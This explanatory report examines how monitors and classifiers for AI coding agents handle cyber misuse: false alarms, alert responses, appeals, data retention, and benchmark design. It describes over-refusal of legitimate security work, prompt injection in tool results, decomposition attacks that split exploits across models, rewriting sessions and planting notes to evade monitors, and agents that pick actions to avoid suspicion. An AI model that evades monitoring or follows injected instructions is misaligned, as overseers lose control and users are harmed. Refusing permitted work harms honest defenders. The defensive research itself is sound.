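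Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times, 40 of them on searches for vulnerabilities in source code. Permitting those searches removes 40 interventions. If the classifier also makes 20 fewer mistaken flags on other work, interventions fall by 60%, but only a third of that fall comes from greater accuracy. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how much of the real 60% fall came from each cause.

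Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 offers separate evidence on the policy change and on accuracy. The policy change lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because people who search compiled programs are more often attackers without access to the source. To measure accuracy, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two Opus models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of the defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

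The defensive sample is the better evidence that the classifier improved, because secure coding and patching counted as benign both before and after the change. This evidence still depends on what the grading model classified as purely defensive.

Anthropic has used the term "false positive" in two ways. In June, it used the term for harmless requests that it deliberately blocks as part of the margin. In the system card, it defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", and discusses the margin separately. Anyone comparing false positive rates between models or companies needs to know whether the rates include deliberate blocks on harmless work.

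Tests on Fable 5.1 don't suggest that its fewer blocks let more attacks through. An automated attacker that could see when it was blocked, rewind and try again had about as little success against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for published vulnerabilities, but never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic reports that they did get a working exploit in four sessions by splitting the task into innocent-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the critical steps.

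*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's early results for Fable 5.2 in its chat product, Claude Code, and Cowork, an agent for office work. Blocks fell by about 55% overall compared with Fable 5.1. Cyber blocks fell by 60% and biology blocks by 40%. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones, and they still block penetration testing and exploit generation. Since Pogorelec reports no newly permitted security work, better accuracy or a smaller safety margin probably explains most of the fall, but the block counts can't show which.

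The two reductions can't be multiplied to show that Fable 5.2 makes only 16% as many cyber interventions as Fable 5, because the September figure is an average per Claude Code session and the November figure counts blocks across three products. The September comparison also used Fable 5's "previous safeguards" as its baseline, presumably the stricter ones from June 30, so part of the improvement may just be a reversal of that change. It can't all be a reversal, because Anthropic also expected significantly fewer false positives than at Fable 5's original launch.

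### What an alert can do

Every response has a cost when the monitor is wrong and leaves an attacker some options when it is right.

| Response | Cost to an honest user | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alert | Some privacy | Carry on until someone reads the log |
| Ask the user to confirm | A few seconds each time | Lie |
| Stop one action | A delay or an unfinished step | Try another route |
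| Fall back to a weaker model | Poorer work on hard tasks | Use whatever the weaker model provides |
| End the session | Unfinished work and the context behind it | Start again |
| Send the session to human review | Privacy, and a wait if work stops meanwhile | Carry on if work doesn't stop |
| Suspend the account | All work with the agent | Open or steal another account |

The formula for the safety margin shows why these responses need different thresholds. Suppose a fallback does 1 unit of harm to an honest user and prevents 100 units when the session is misuse. It does more good than harm if more than about 1% of flagged sessions are misuse. That condition is met at the 0.56% false positive rate, where 1.6% of flagged sessions are misuse, but not at 5.44%, where only 0.17% are.

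Now suppose that suspending an account does 500 units of harm if the user is honest and prevents 1,000 units if the user is misusing the agent. The operator would need to be at least 33% sure of misuse. An alert doesn't provide nearly that much certainty at either false positive rate, so an alert from this monitor should never be enough by itself to suspend an account. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the harms precisely, but the conclusion about suspension would hold even if the numbers changed a lot.

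How much harm a response prevents also depends on what the agent is about to do. Reading a malware sample harms nobody, but running an exploit against a live server might do irreversible damage. A monitor could therefore hold an attack for a second check at the same score at which it would let the agent read a sample. Holding a single action is particularly useful here because it gives a slower monitor or a person time to review it without ending the job.

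Asking the user to confirm an action works best when the agent, rather than the user, is under suspicion. It protects victims of prompt injection far better than it stops malicious users. If hidden instructions in a file have led an agent to send credentials to an outside address, the owner of those credentials will refuse the transfer. A user who is stealing credentials will approve it, and the criminals in Cisco Talos's logs readily gave false assurances. Frequent confirmation requests also lead people to turn the checks off, as OpenAI found with Codex.

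With a fallback, the user still gets an answer. Anthropic tells Fable users when a fallback happens, and regards a reply from Opus as a much better experience than a refusal. The fallback also limits attackers to the help they could get from a model that was already available. Anthropic found that the classifiers triggered consistently across its cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as Opus 4.8 would have.

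That reasoning holds only if the stronger model hasn't already contributed. In three of the Trajectory Labs sessions, a weaker model assembled an exploit from generic, defensive or educational material that Fable 5.1 had written. A mid-session fallback could produce the same combination, because the weaker model takes over a conversation that contains the stronger model's work. The operator should keep monitoring after the switch and judge the weaker model's output together with what came before.

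Ending a session may do little to stop a determined attacker, who can open another one. If the monitor doesn't link sessions, the evidence from the first is lost. An honest user loses the context the agent had built up and has to pay for the agent to read the files again.

Suspending an account makes most sense after a person has read the trace and found repeated, deliberate misuse. Even then, the account's owner may not be the attacker. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) notes that some of the misuse Anthropic has seen involved stolen enterprise credentials. If the attacker is using a stolen key, revoking it stops the attacker and lets everyone else in the organisation keep working.

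### Sessions that stay blocked

A single flag can make a whole session unusable. The agent sends its history to the model with every call, so if a classifier reads the full request and flags a passage in it, the next request will contain the same passage. The user can type "ok" and get blocked again. After one false alarm, another is nearly certain at every later step.

*Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (yurukusa, 2026), a page by an independent Claude Code user, collects reports of blocked work from people who were flashing firmware onto their own devices, auditing their own systems or hardening their own software. In one case, the trigger was apparently a 17,000-line blocklist that the agent had printed into the conversation. The page dates from June 3, before Fable 5, and relays other users' complaints to promote a paid newsletter, so it is weak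 evidence of how the classifier worked. But its explanation fits Anthropic's later statement that the checks on its newer Opus models cover everything the model reads.

Users have several ways out:

- They can clear the conversation or start a new one, at the price of rebuilding the context.
- They can switch to a model with looser safeguards. According to yurukusa, work that an Opus model blocked often went through on Sonnet.
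- They can keep large security files out of the history by having the agent count matches or read the first 200 lines instead of printing the whole file.

yurukusa also recommends discussing exploits in one session and running commands in another. This may well prevent false alarms, but it also separates the commands from the discussion that explains them, and attackers split up their work in much the same way. A monitor that links sessions might become more suspicious of a user who follows the advice.

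The simplest of the better remedies is for the operator to record why a passage triggered an alert and, once a second check has cleared it, stop that passage from triggering another. The monitor must still use the passage as context. In the adaptation session, clearing the malware sample should prevent a second alert about the sample itself, but the later request to change it should still count toward an alert.

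Another remedy is to replace the flagged text in the history with a short description. This works when the agent has read a blocklist by accident, but not when a malware analyst needs the exact bytes. Software could also roll the session back to just before the block, so that the user loses one step instead of a day's work.

An attacker who can see each block, rewind the session and try different wording will gradually learn what gets through. Anthropic gives its own automated attacker this ability, with up to 400 calls per task, to make the test demanding. An operator who offers rewinding should therefore limit how often a user can return to the same point, or send the session to review after several attempts at the same request.

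### Appeals

A user who can't get past a mistaken block needs someone to correct it. In June, yurukusa complained that the feedback commands were missing from some versions of the product. Yurukusa's page also reported that the Cyber Verification Program, which users had tried to use to appeal blocks, often rejected individual developers automatically. Since October, individuals have been able to apply for Defense Access, but verification loosens the safeguards for future work and doesn't determine whether a past block was wrong.

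To handle an appeal, the operator has to find the event. yurukusa advises users to save the identifier shown with each block and to submit two nearly identical messages, one that passes and one that doesn't. Under the same identifier, the operator should record the score, the threshold, the policy version, the passage that triggered the alert, and whether the monitor or the model itself refused.

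The reviewer then has to decide whether the monitor misclassified the session or correctly applied a policy that the user dislikes. If the monitor misclassified a detection rule as new malware, the reviewer can restore the session and correct the label for use in later training. A penetration tester blocked by Fable has run into the policy as written and needs a different kind of access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs such organisations to apply for Mythos. A request in the safety margin is an awkward case because the user did nothing wrong and the classifier worked as Anthropic intended.

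Appeals are a poor measure of how often the monitor is wrong. Most people whose requests are blocked will rephrase them or give up rather than appeal, and attackers can appeal too. The operator would get a fairer estimate of how many alerts were false by also reviewing a random sample of them.

An operator has reason not to explain exactly which words set off an alert, because attackers can also learn from the explanation. But a user can't contest a decision that comes with no reason. A message such as "the agent tried to contact a server outside your stated scope" gives an honest user something to correct and tells an attacker little they didn't already know.

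Suspending a user requires more care than blocking a request. The user should be able to appeal to someone other than the person who made the decision, and retrieve their files while the appeal is pending. A company in the middle of an incident can't wait days for an answer, so its appeal should be reviewed before one about a hobby project.

### Who may read a flagged session

When an organisation has zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep its prompts and outputs, so nobody can review its sessions later. Safeguards can still check each request as it passes, but they can't detect patterns that emerge over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of an attacker who resubmits a prompt hundreds of times with small changes, hoping that one version gets through.

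From June 9, Anthropic therefore required these organisations to accept 30-day retention if they wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Its employees could read a conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers used tools that prevented copying and downloading, and a log that they couldn't alter recorded every access. Anthropic deleted the data automatically after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law required keeping it.

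A customer who was blocked by mistake could therefore ask Anthropic to look at the evidence. Anthropic also said that it kept the data partly to reduce false positives. But many customers, particularly in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models on these terms. Banks and law firms handle material that only certain people may see, which excludes employees of an AI company.

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced on September 1, customers review suspected misuse themselves. They can store their prompts and outputs in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop attack tools or the use of stolen credentials. Anthropic sends any flags to the customer, whose staff decide what to do about them.

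By late November the system was in public beta. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that each alert arrives as a "Safety Case", which the security team can fetch from its storage or feed into the software it already uses for other alerts. The case contains no prompts or responses, so someone who sees the alert doesn't automatically see the conversation. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the stored conversations. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards.

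The customer's reviewers have a large advantage over Anthropic's because they can find out what the user was allowed to do. They can look up the contract for a penetration test, check who owns a server, or ask the engineer. This evidence could settle many cases that the session text leaves open.

They also have to review the false alarms. A company with 10,000 sessions a day, the same 0.56% false alarm rate and one misusing session in 10,000 would receive about 56 false alerts a day and, on average, less than one true alert. At ten minutes each, the false alerts would take more than nine hours to review. The real burden may be much lower, since the system looks for serious misuse over many requests rather than single suspicious steps. Still, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the design feedback came from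 a self-selected group of large buyers. A smaller firm may have nobody to read the alerts.

The arrangement relies on the customer to act in good faith. It suits a bank that wants to know whether an intruder has stolen one of its keys. If the organisation itself is attacking others, the alert goes to people who have a reason to ignore it. Protection then depends more on Anthropic's real-time classifiers, which continue to work, and on the company's choice of which organisations are eligible.

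Anthropic also gives up data it would need to improve the monitor, since according to Pogorelec it doesn't use the stored conversations to train models or classifiers. When a customer's analyst finds that a detection rule quoting malware triggered an alert, that finding clears the analyst's colleague but isn't automatically used to correct the classifier, which may flag the next such rule. Unless customers choose to report false alarms, the organisations with the most sensitive security work will contribute the least to reducing them.

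## Testing a monitor on sessions full of incidental content

Badly chosen test sessions can make a poor monitor look excellent. Suppose a test contains 1,000 sessions in which users attack someone with malware and 1,000 in which users fix bugs in ordinary web applications. A program that flagged every session containing malware would classify all 2,000 correctly. In use, it would also flag every session in which an analyst examines malware, but the test couldn't reveal this because none of its harmless sessions contains malware.

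A fair test needs harmless sessions with as much dangerous text as the harmful ones. Its labels have to mark where the harm starts, so that the tester can tell a well-timed alert from one that happened to fire during the harmless early part of a session. The tester also has to report errors per session.

### The Oxford benchmark

The benchmark that Pramod and colleagues published at the University of Oxford in October 2026 goes some way towards this. It has 6,219 traces.

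| Part | Traces | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 1,165 | 582 harmful goals split into requests, and 583 harmless jobs of the same shape |
| Decomposition with distractions | 582 | The same harmful goals with harmless requests mixed in |
| Refusal twins | 1,644 | Copies of harmful sessions that end when the agent refuses |
| Prompt injection | 2,828 | Sessions in which a tool result contains an outsider's instruction |

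For each harmful trace, the benchmark marks a harm window,

$$W=[E,\,O_{\text{exec}}].$$

$E$ is the message in which the agent first commits to a harmful action, and $O_{\text{exec}}$ is the tool call that carries out the attacker's overall goal. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls inside the window.

In one trace of 72 messages, numbered from 0, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it to a company's staff at message 25. It logs in with a stolen password at message 51, then emails the company's financial data to the attacker at message 68. The window for a timely flag runs from message 25 to message 68, so a first flag at message 14 is early and one at message 71 is late. Most windows are much shorter, with a median of 10 messages for decomposition attacks and 2 for injections.

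Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 were prompts for general-purpose language models and three used guard models. They ran all 14 prompts on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.6 27B, and the three main prompts on up to eight other models.

### Malicious text in the harmless sessions

The injection traces are the most useful part of the benchmark for studying incidental content, because even the harmless sessions contain malicious text. They start from recorded runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which an attacker has planted an instruction in a tool result. Pramod and colleagues cut each run where the agent read the planted instruction, then had Gemma write different continuations. In the harmful versions the agent obeys the instruction, and in the harmless version it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's job.

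They used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well each monitor separated harmful sessions from harmless ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The last two columns of the table below show results when each monitor may flag up to 10% of harmless sessions. The prompted monitors ran on Gemma.

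| Monitor | AUC, decomposition | AUC, injection | Injected sessions flagged | First flag well timed, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the agent's latest message only | 0.904 | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Reads the whole session, judges what the tasks add up to | 0.960 | 0.521 | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| Reads the whole session, judges the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
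| Picks out suspicious quotations, then judges those | 0.953 | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.913 | 0.803 | 49.1% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.897 | 0.634 | 24.2% | 21.3% |

(The guard models' decomposition figures leave out the sessions with distractions.)

The monitor that judged what the tasks added up to was the best of these at detecting decomposition attacks, but it was little better than chance at detecting injections. It gave the maximum score to 63% of the harmless injection sessions, so even the highest threshold would have flagged them. Pramod and colleagues then gave the same model the same history but asked it, at each of the agent's messages, to rate only the latest action. That raised the AUC to 0.985.

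This is good evidence for judging an agent by what it does rather than what it reads, but that is probably harder in malware work. An agent that obeys a planted instruction does something plainly different from its job, such as sending money to a stranger. An agent that writes a detection rule and one that alters malware both produce text containing malware, so their actions look more alike.

The guard models did poorly on injections partly because their lists of harms have no entry for an agent that follows somebody else's instruction. Giving Llama Guard 4 the benchmark's own list of prohibited content didn't help.

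A larger model did help. On injections, the action-judging monitor's share of well-timed flags rose from 26% with a 2-billion-parameter model to 94% with a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family. Asking for step-by-step reasoning greatly increased output for little or no gain. In tests of four other prompts on decomposition attacks, Qwen3.6 produced 38 to 113 times as much output when asked to reason, and its AUC fell slightly every time. Gemma's AUC rose a little, with 49 to 80 times as much output on the prompts with recorded counts.

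### Flags that come too early

Even the monitors with the best timing flagged many decomposition attacks before the harm window opened. With Gemma, the best-timed monitor judged suspicious quotations, and its first flag was well timed in 49.5% of harmful sessions. The best result with Qwen3.6 was 53.8%, or 56.2% on sessions without distractions.

These figures are optimistic because Pramod and colleagues picked each threshold after seeing the scores on the test sessions. When they fixed thresholds on separate harmless sessions instead, Gemma's well-timed share fell by about 12 percentage points on average. In one such split, the action-judging monitor's share dropped from 43.3% to 21.4%. The threshold affects timing because a stricter one can delay the first flag until it falls inside the window.

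Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of the early flags and found good reason for all but one. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for a target's credentials, and two were on steps that were already harmful. The remaining flag was on the agent reading the operator's own mailbox.

Whether a flag on a drafted phishing message is early depends on the policy. Under the benchmark's labelling instructions, a draft harms nobody until someone sends it. If an agent altered a malware sample and sent it to the attacker ten steps later, the harm window would open only when the agent sent it. That is too late for a policy that prohibits modifying malware, because the user can copy the altered sample out of the session as soon as it exists. A tester who uses the harm window for cyber misuse should open it when the agent starts to produce the prohibited material.

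### Refusal twins

A refusal twin is a copy of a harmful session up to a chosen point, followed by a final message in which the agent refuses to continue. Pramod and colleagues made three twins from each of 548 harmful sessions. The agent refuses at its first harmful step in one twin, at the final goal in another, and somewhere between the two in the third.

If the agent refuses at its first harmful step, it has done nothing harmful, so the benchmark counts any flag as a false positive. Monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these sessions on most models, even though their thresholds were set to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless sessions. Nearly all the flags came before the refusal, on the same preparatory steps that caused early flags elsewhere.

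The monitor that judged the tasks as a whole flagged between 82% and 99% of the twins on nine of the ten models. It also reacted to the refusal itself, which most of the models scored between 8 and 9.3 out of 10. When an agent declines because the requests look like fraud, its refusal gives reasons to suspect the user, and a monitor looking for bad intent treats those reasons as confirmation.

These percentages don't estimate how often a monitor would interrupt honest people, because the user in every twin is pursuing a harmful goal. Under Reflection AI's policy, a harmful request still counts as harmful when the agent refuses it, so some of these flags would be correct. The twins are better for checking whether a monitor distinguishes an agent that complies from one that refuses. To learn how a monitor treats defenders, a tester would also need twins in which the agent wrongly refuses an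 honest analyst, and would check whether one mistaken refusal makes the monitor more likely to flag the rest of the session.

### Limits of the benchmark

Gemma wrote the continuations and simulated the tools. In the decomposition sessions it was shown the attacker's goal, so it might have left clues that a real agent wouldn't. Pramod and colleagues rewrote 50 harmful sessions without showing Gemma the goal, and one monitor's AUC after eight messages barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.881. This makes a leak from seeing the goal unlikely, but it doesn't rule out other leaks.

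A language model, Claude Opus 5, marked where harm began in the decomposition traces. It found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 supposedly harmful traces. When an OpenAI model labelled 40 of the traces under the same instructions, the two models chose the same message in 27. The refusal twins use an earlier set of labels, which differ from the newer ones on the first harmful step in 294 of the 548 original sessions.

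When the limit on flagged harmless sessions was 2% instead of 10%, Gemma's three main monitors had no usable threshold in five of the six combinations of monitor and attack type. An office assistant that reads a planted email also differs greatly from an analyst's agent that reads thousands of lines of malware.

### SWE-chat and CyberSecEval

Alfano and colleagues used two public datasets, SWE-chat and CyberSecEval, to look for false alarms. SWE-chat has long, real sessions but may have little security work, while CyberSecEval has security requests but no sessions.

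The sessions in SWE-chat come from more than 700 public repositories and include tool results. The developers who contributed sessions chose to install a logging tool and publish the logs, so the collection doesn't cover companies' private code. Baumann and colleagues estimate that about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. They sorted prompts by purpose, such as debugging or testing, but had no category for security, so their results don't show how much of the collection is security work.

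The logging tool also publishes a session only when the user commits code. A developer whose session was blocked by a safeguard may well have given up without committing anything, so the sessions that monitors already interrupt could be missing. An analyst who reads a malware sample and writes a report may also have no code to commit. Before release, Baumann and colleagues removed passwords, access keys and personal details, including some text that a monitor might flag.

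CyberSecEval's harmless requests that resemble attacks come from its false-refusal test, and its harmful requests come from a separate test about known attack techniques. According to Meta's *Running the MITRE and False Refusal Rate (FRR) Benchmarks*, the attack-technique test collects a model's answer to each prompt, and a second model then expands that answer. The test is about models' answers, so only the prompts are useful for testing a monitor, and they come with no repository, log or earlier conversation. Because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different tests, a monitor might also separate them partly by how they are written.

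None of these datasets consists of malware analysis or incident response sessions. The prompts Campbell and colleagues collected from student defenders come from relevant work, but they too are single prompts rather than sessions. An operator with many security users would have to build its own test for those users.

### A test with four cells

The test should cross the content of a session with the user's purpose, which gives four cells.

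| | Harmless purpose | Harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous content** | Write a detection rule for a malware sample | Adapt the sample for use against a new target |
| **Ordinary content** | Repair a failing test | Wipe a company's billing records under the pretext of a clean-up |

The program that flags any session containing malware would score an AUC of 0.5 if each cell held the same number of sessions, because it would flag every session in the top row and none in the bottom row, whatever the user was doing. The tester should report the four rates separately, because a low average can hide frequent flags on security work.

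Within the top row, the sessions should come in matched pairs that share the same files, opening request and tool results. The detection and adaptation sessions that start from one malware sample are one such pair. The monitor cannot tell the two sessions apart until they diverge, so any flag before that point is a reaction to the shared material. Each set of files should appear in several pairs with different wording, so that a monitor cannot pass by recognising a few phrases. Some harmful requests should be blunt and others as vague as "get it working for the other network".

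Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, used a similar comparison to test agents. They wrote harmless versions of harmful computer tasks, with the same structure and difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 59.6% of the harmful tasks and 82.7% of the harmless ones, and it refused none of the harmless ones, so its failures on the harmful tasks came largely from refusals rather than lack of skill. They also tested language models as monitors of the harmful tasks, and the models were right 77% of the time on average.

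Their agents worked on real, isolated machines, and a program then checked the result, such as whether the firewall was off. Copying this setup would avoid invented tool results and give the tester a reliable record of what the agent did. The tester would still have to decide, when writing the scenario, whether the user had permission, since administrators turn off firewalls too.

**Where the text comes from.** In some test sessions the user should paste a server log, and in others the agent should open the same log as a file. If a monitor flags many more harmless sessions when the user pastes the log, it is probably mistaking commands quoted in the log for the user's own. The tests should also vary where harmful instructions appear. A monitor that catches a request the user types should also catch it when the user puts it in a file and tells the agent to follow the file.

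**Session length.** Sessions in all four cells should come in short and long versions, with ordinary work added before, between and after the important steps. In the Oxford benchmark, harmful sessions with distractions average 42.1 messages, while the harmless sessions in the same comparison average 27.6, so length alone could make the harmful ones easier to catch. Very long sessions are scarce. In Alfano and colleagues' comparison of detection at different depths, only 29 traces had chunks with at least 128,000 tokens before them.

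Some harmless sessions should include a file in which an intruder has planted text meant to provoke a block, such as a comment full of exploit code unrelated to the job. The tester can then measure how many extra sessions the monitor stops because of the text. Some harmful sessions should include text meant to prevent a block, such as a note to the monitor claiming that an auditor has approved the work.

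Invented sessions let the tester control the user's purpose, but they lack the clutter of a real investigation. Analysts and incident responders could agree to contribute sessions from their own work. The logs may contain data from customers who haven't agreed to share it, so the safest arrangement is for each company to run the monitor on its own machines and share only scores and labels. If a session has to leave the company, realistic fake passwords should replace the real ones, since deleting them would change what the monitor reads. The recording should start when the session does, so that it includes blocked and abandoned work.

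Because criminals won't volunteer their sessions, a professional testing team could play outsiders on a practice network and label its work as though it were unauthorized.

### What to measure

The tester should set every threshold on separate sessions, freeze it, and only then run the test. The main results would be:

- the share of harmless sessions flagged, given separately for dangerous and ordinary content
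- the share of harmful sessions flagged, with the same split
- the share of first flags that fall before, inside and after the harm window
- the share of sessions flagged again after the user has gone back to harmless work
- the change in each rate when the same text moves, the session grows or someone plants a trigger

Counting the distinct scores a monitor produces can also reveal faults, and it requires no labels. Pramod and colleagues found that Qwen3.6, with its default settings, spent its whole output allowance on reasoning and never reached a score. Their software recorded the lowest score each time, and the AUC was exactly 0.5. With reasoning turned off, the same monitor reached 0.967. The number of distinct scores had fallen from 303 to 10 in the faulty run, so a count would have exposed the problem.

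### How many sessions the test needs

Alfano and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 Flash on 3,217 harmless SWE-chat sessions and it flagged none of them. That doesn't mean its false positive rate is zero. If a monitor flags none of $n$ independent sessions, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval they use, called a Wilson interval, is

$$u=\frac{1.96^2}{n+1.96^2}.$$

For 3,217 sessions, $u$ is 0.12%. A provider with a million harmless sessions a day could therefore get about 1,200 false alarms a day from a monitor that raised none in testing.

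| Harmless sessions tested, none flagged | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 380 | 1.0% |
| 3,217 | 0.12% |
| 20,574 | 0.019% |
| 38,400 | 0.010% |

The fourth row gives the size of a real collection. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 that developers had exported with another tool, SpecStory. Running a monitor on all of them would make the estimate for everyday programming more precise but would do little to improve the estimate for malware analysts, whose sessions need a separate sample. Even to show that the monitor flags fewer than 1% of analysts' sessions, the tester would need more than 380 of them, with none flagged.

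Measuring a rate takes more sessions than showing that it is low. If the true rate is about 0.5%, measuring it to within 0.1 percentage points takes roughly 19,000 sessions.

All these numbers are calculated as if sessions were independent, but sessions from the same repository, user or investigation usually aren't. Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 19.3% of harmless sessions from Gray Swan, which is consistent with 11 flags in 57 sessions. If those sessions were independent, the standard error, a measure of how much chance could shift the result, would be about 5.2 percentage points. Alfano and colleagues kept related sessions together in the calculation and got 8.57, so the 57 sessions carry about as much information as 21 independent ones. Similarly, a tester may learn little more from fifty sessions about one break-in than from a handful.

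Matched pairs make better use of a small sample, because the two sessions in a pair differ only in what the tester changed. Suppose a tester has 1,000 pairs of harmless sessions, and the two sessions in each pair are identical except that one contains malware. The monitor flags only the malware version in 40 pairs and only the ordinary version in 5. The malware raised the false positive rate by 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2.2 to 4.8. Pairs where the monitor flags both versions or neither don't affect the estimated difference.

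### When labellers disagree

Some sessions will have no agreed label. The experts in Linder et al. disagreed about individual prompts, and a session contains much more to disagree about.

When AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, built a benchmark of vulnerable and safe code, it stopped scoring any sample that reviewers disagreed about instead of relabeling it. A mistaken objection could therefore remove a sample but couldn't add a wrong label. A human review of 100 of the remaining samples found no errors, although by the formula above the true error rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

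Leaving out disputed sessions would make a misuse test too easy, because they are often on the boundary between analysing an attack and helping with it, where a monitor is most likely to fail. The tester can exclude them from the main result but should also report the results with all of them counted as harmless and with all of them counted as harmful.

Suppose a monitor flags 5 of 1,000 sessions that everyone considers harmless and 30 of 50 disputed ones. Its false positive rate is 0.5% without the disputed sessions and 3.3% if all of them are harmless. An operator who knew only the first figure could get far more complaints than expected.

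Labellers should work without seeing the monitor's score, which could sway them, and should record the reason for each label. If two labellers disagree because only one thinks the user had permission, the scenario should state more clearly what the user was permitted to do. If they agree on the facts and still choose different labels, the policy needs to be fixed.

### Contamination

A monitor can do well on a test because its underlying language model was trained on the test material. SWE-chat and CyberSecEval are public, so they may be in the training data of such models. Similarly, a model trained on many reports about a famous malware sample may recognise that sample but perform poorly on an unfamiliar one that an incident responder brings it.

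The tester should keep part of the test private and write new sessions after the models' training cutoff. Generating new sessions needn't take much computing time. Pramod and colleagues estimate that generating their whole benchmark took 8 to 11 hours on one high-end graphics processor, not counting retries and checks.

Related sessions can also end up in both the training and test sets. If a probe trains on one analyst's session about a sample and is tested on a colleague's session about the same sample, the result is weak evidence of how well it handles new malware. Alfano and colleagues kept conversations that their sources had grouped together on the same side of the split. A malware test should likewise keep each malware family, repository and incident on one side.

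Combining real harmless sessions with invented attacks creates a different weakness, which is that a monitor could separate the two groups by writing style. People's prompts are full of typing errors and half-finished thoughts, while a language model's usually aren't. A quick check is to train a simple classifier on features unrelated to misuse, such as message length and punctuation. If it can distinguish the harmful sessions from the harmless ones, a monitor could be using the same shortcut.

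### Attackers who adapt

A recorded attack can't change course when a monitor flags it, as a real attacker could. Pramod and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by having a language model rewrite recorded sessions to avoid detection. The model could reword the agent's commentary and the planted instructions but couldn't change the agent's tool calls. It had five attempts per session and received the monitor's reason for the flag after each failure.

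The rewriting rarely worked. It succeeded against the action-judging monitor in none of 40 injection sessions and 1 of 40 decomposition sessions, at the threshold that allowed 10% false positives. The best result against any monitor was 5 of 40. This suggests that rewording alone doesn't easily fool a monitor that focuses on actions, but a real attacker could also choose different actions.

Pramod and colleagues contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks in which the agent is the adversary and picks its actions to avoid suspicion. At a false positive rate of 1%, a monitor running on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials. The benchmark tests agents that turn against their operators, so this result doesn't carry over directly to malicious users, but it does show how much harder detection can become when the attacker controls what the agent does.

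A live test should let the attacker see each block, go back, change the plan and open new sessions. The tester must check that every successful evasion still causes the intended harm, because an attacker can always avoid detection by abandoning the attack. In Pramod and colleagues' early trials, unconstrained rewriting of a session removed the harm 30% to 60% of the time.

Test results should include the number of attempts the attacker had. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than that. Each time the operator retrains the monitor to stop the attacks that worked, the next test should use new attacks. The operator should also rerun the harmless sessions that contain dangerous content, because the retrained monitor may have started stopping analysts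 as well.
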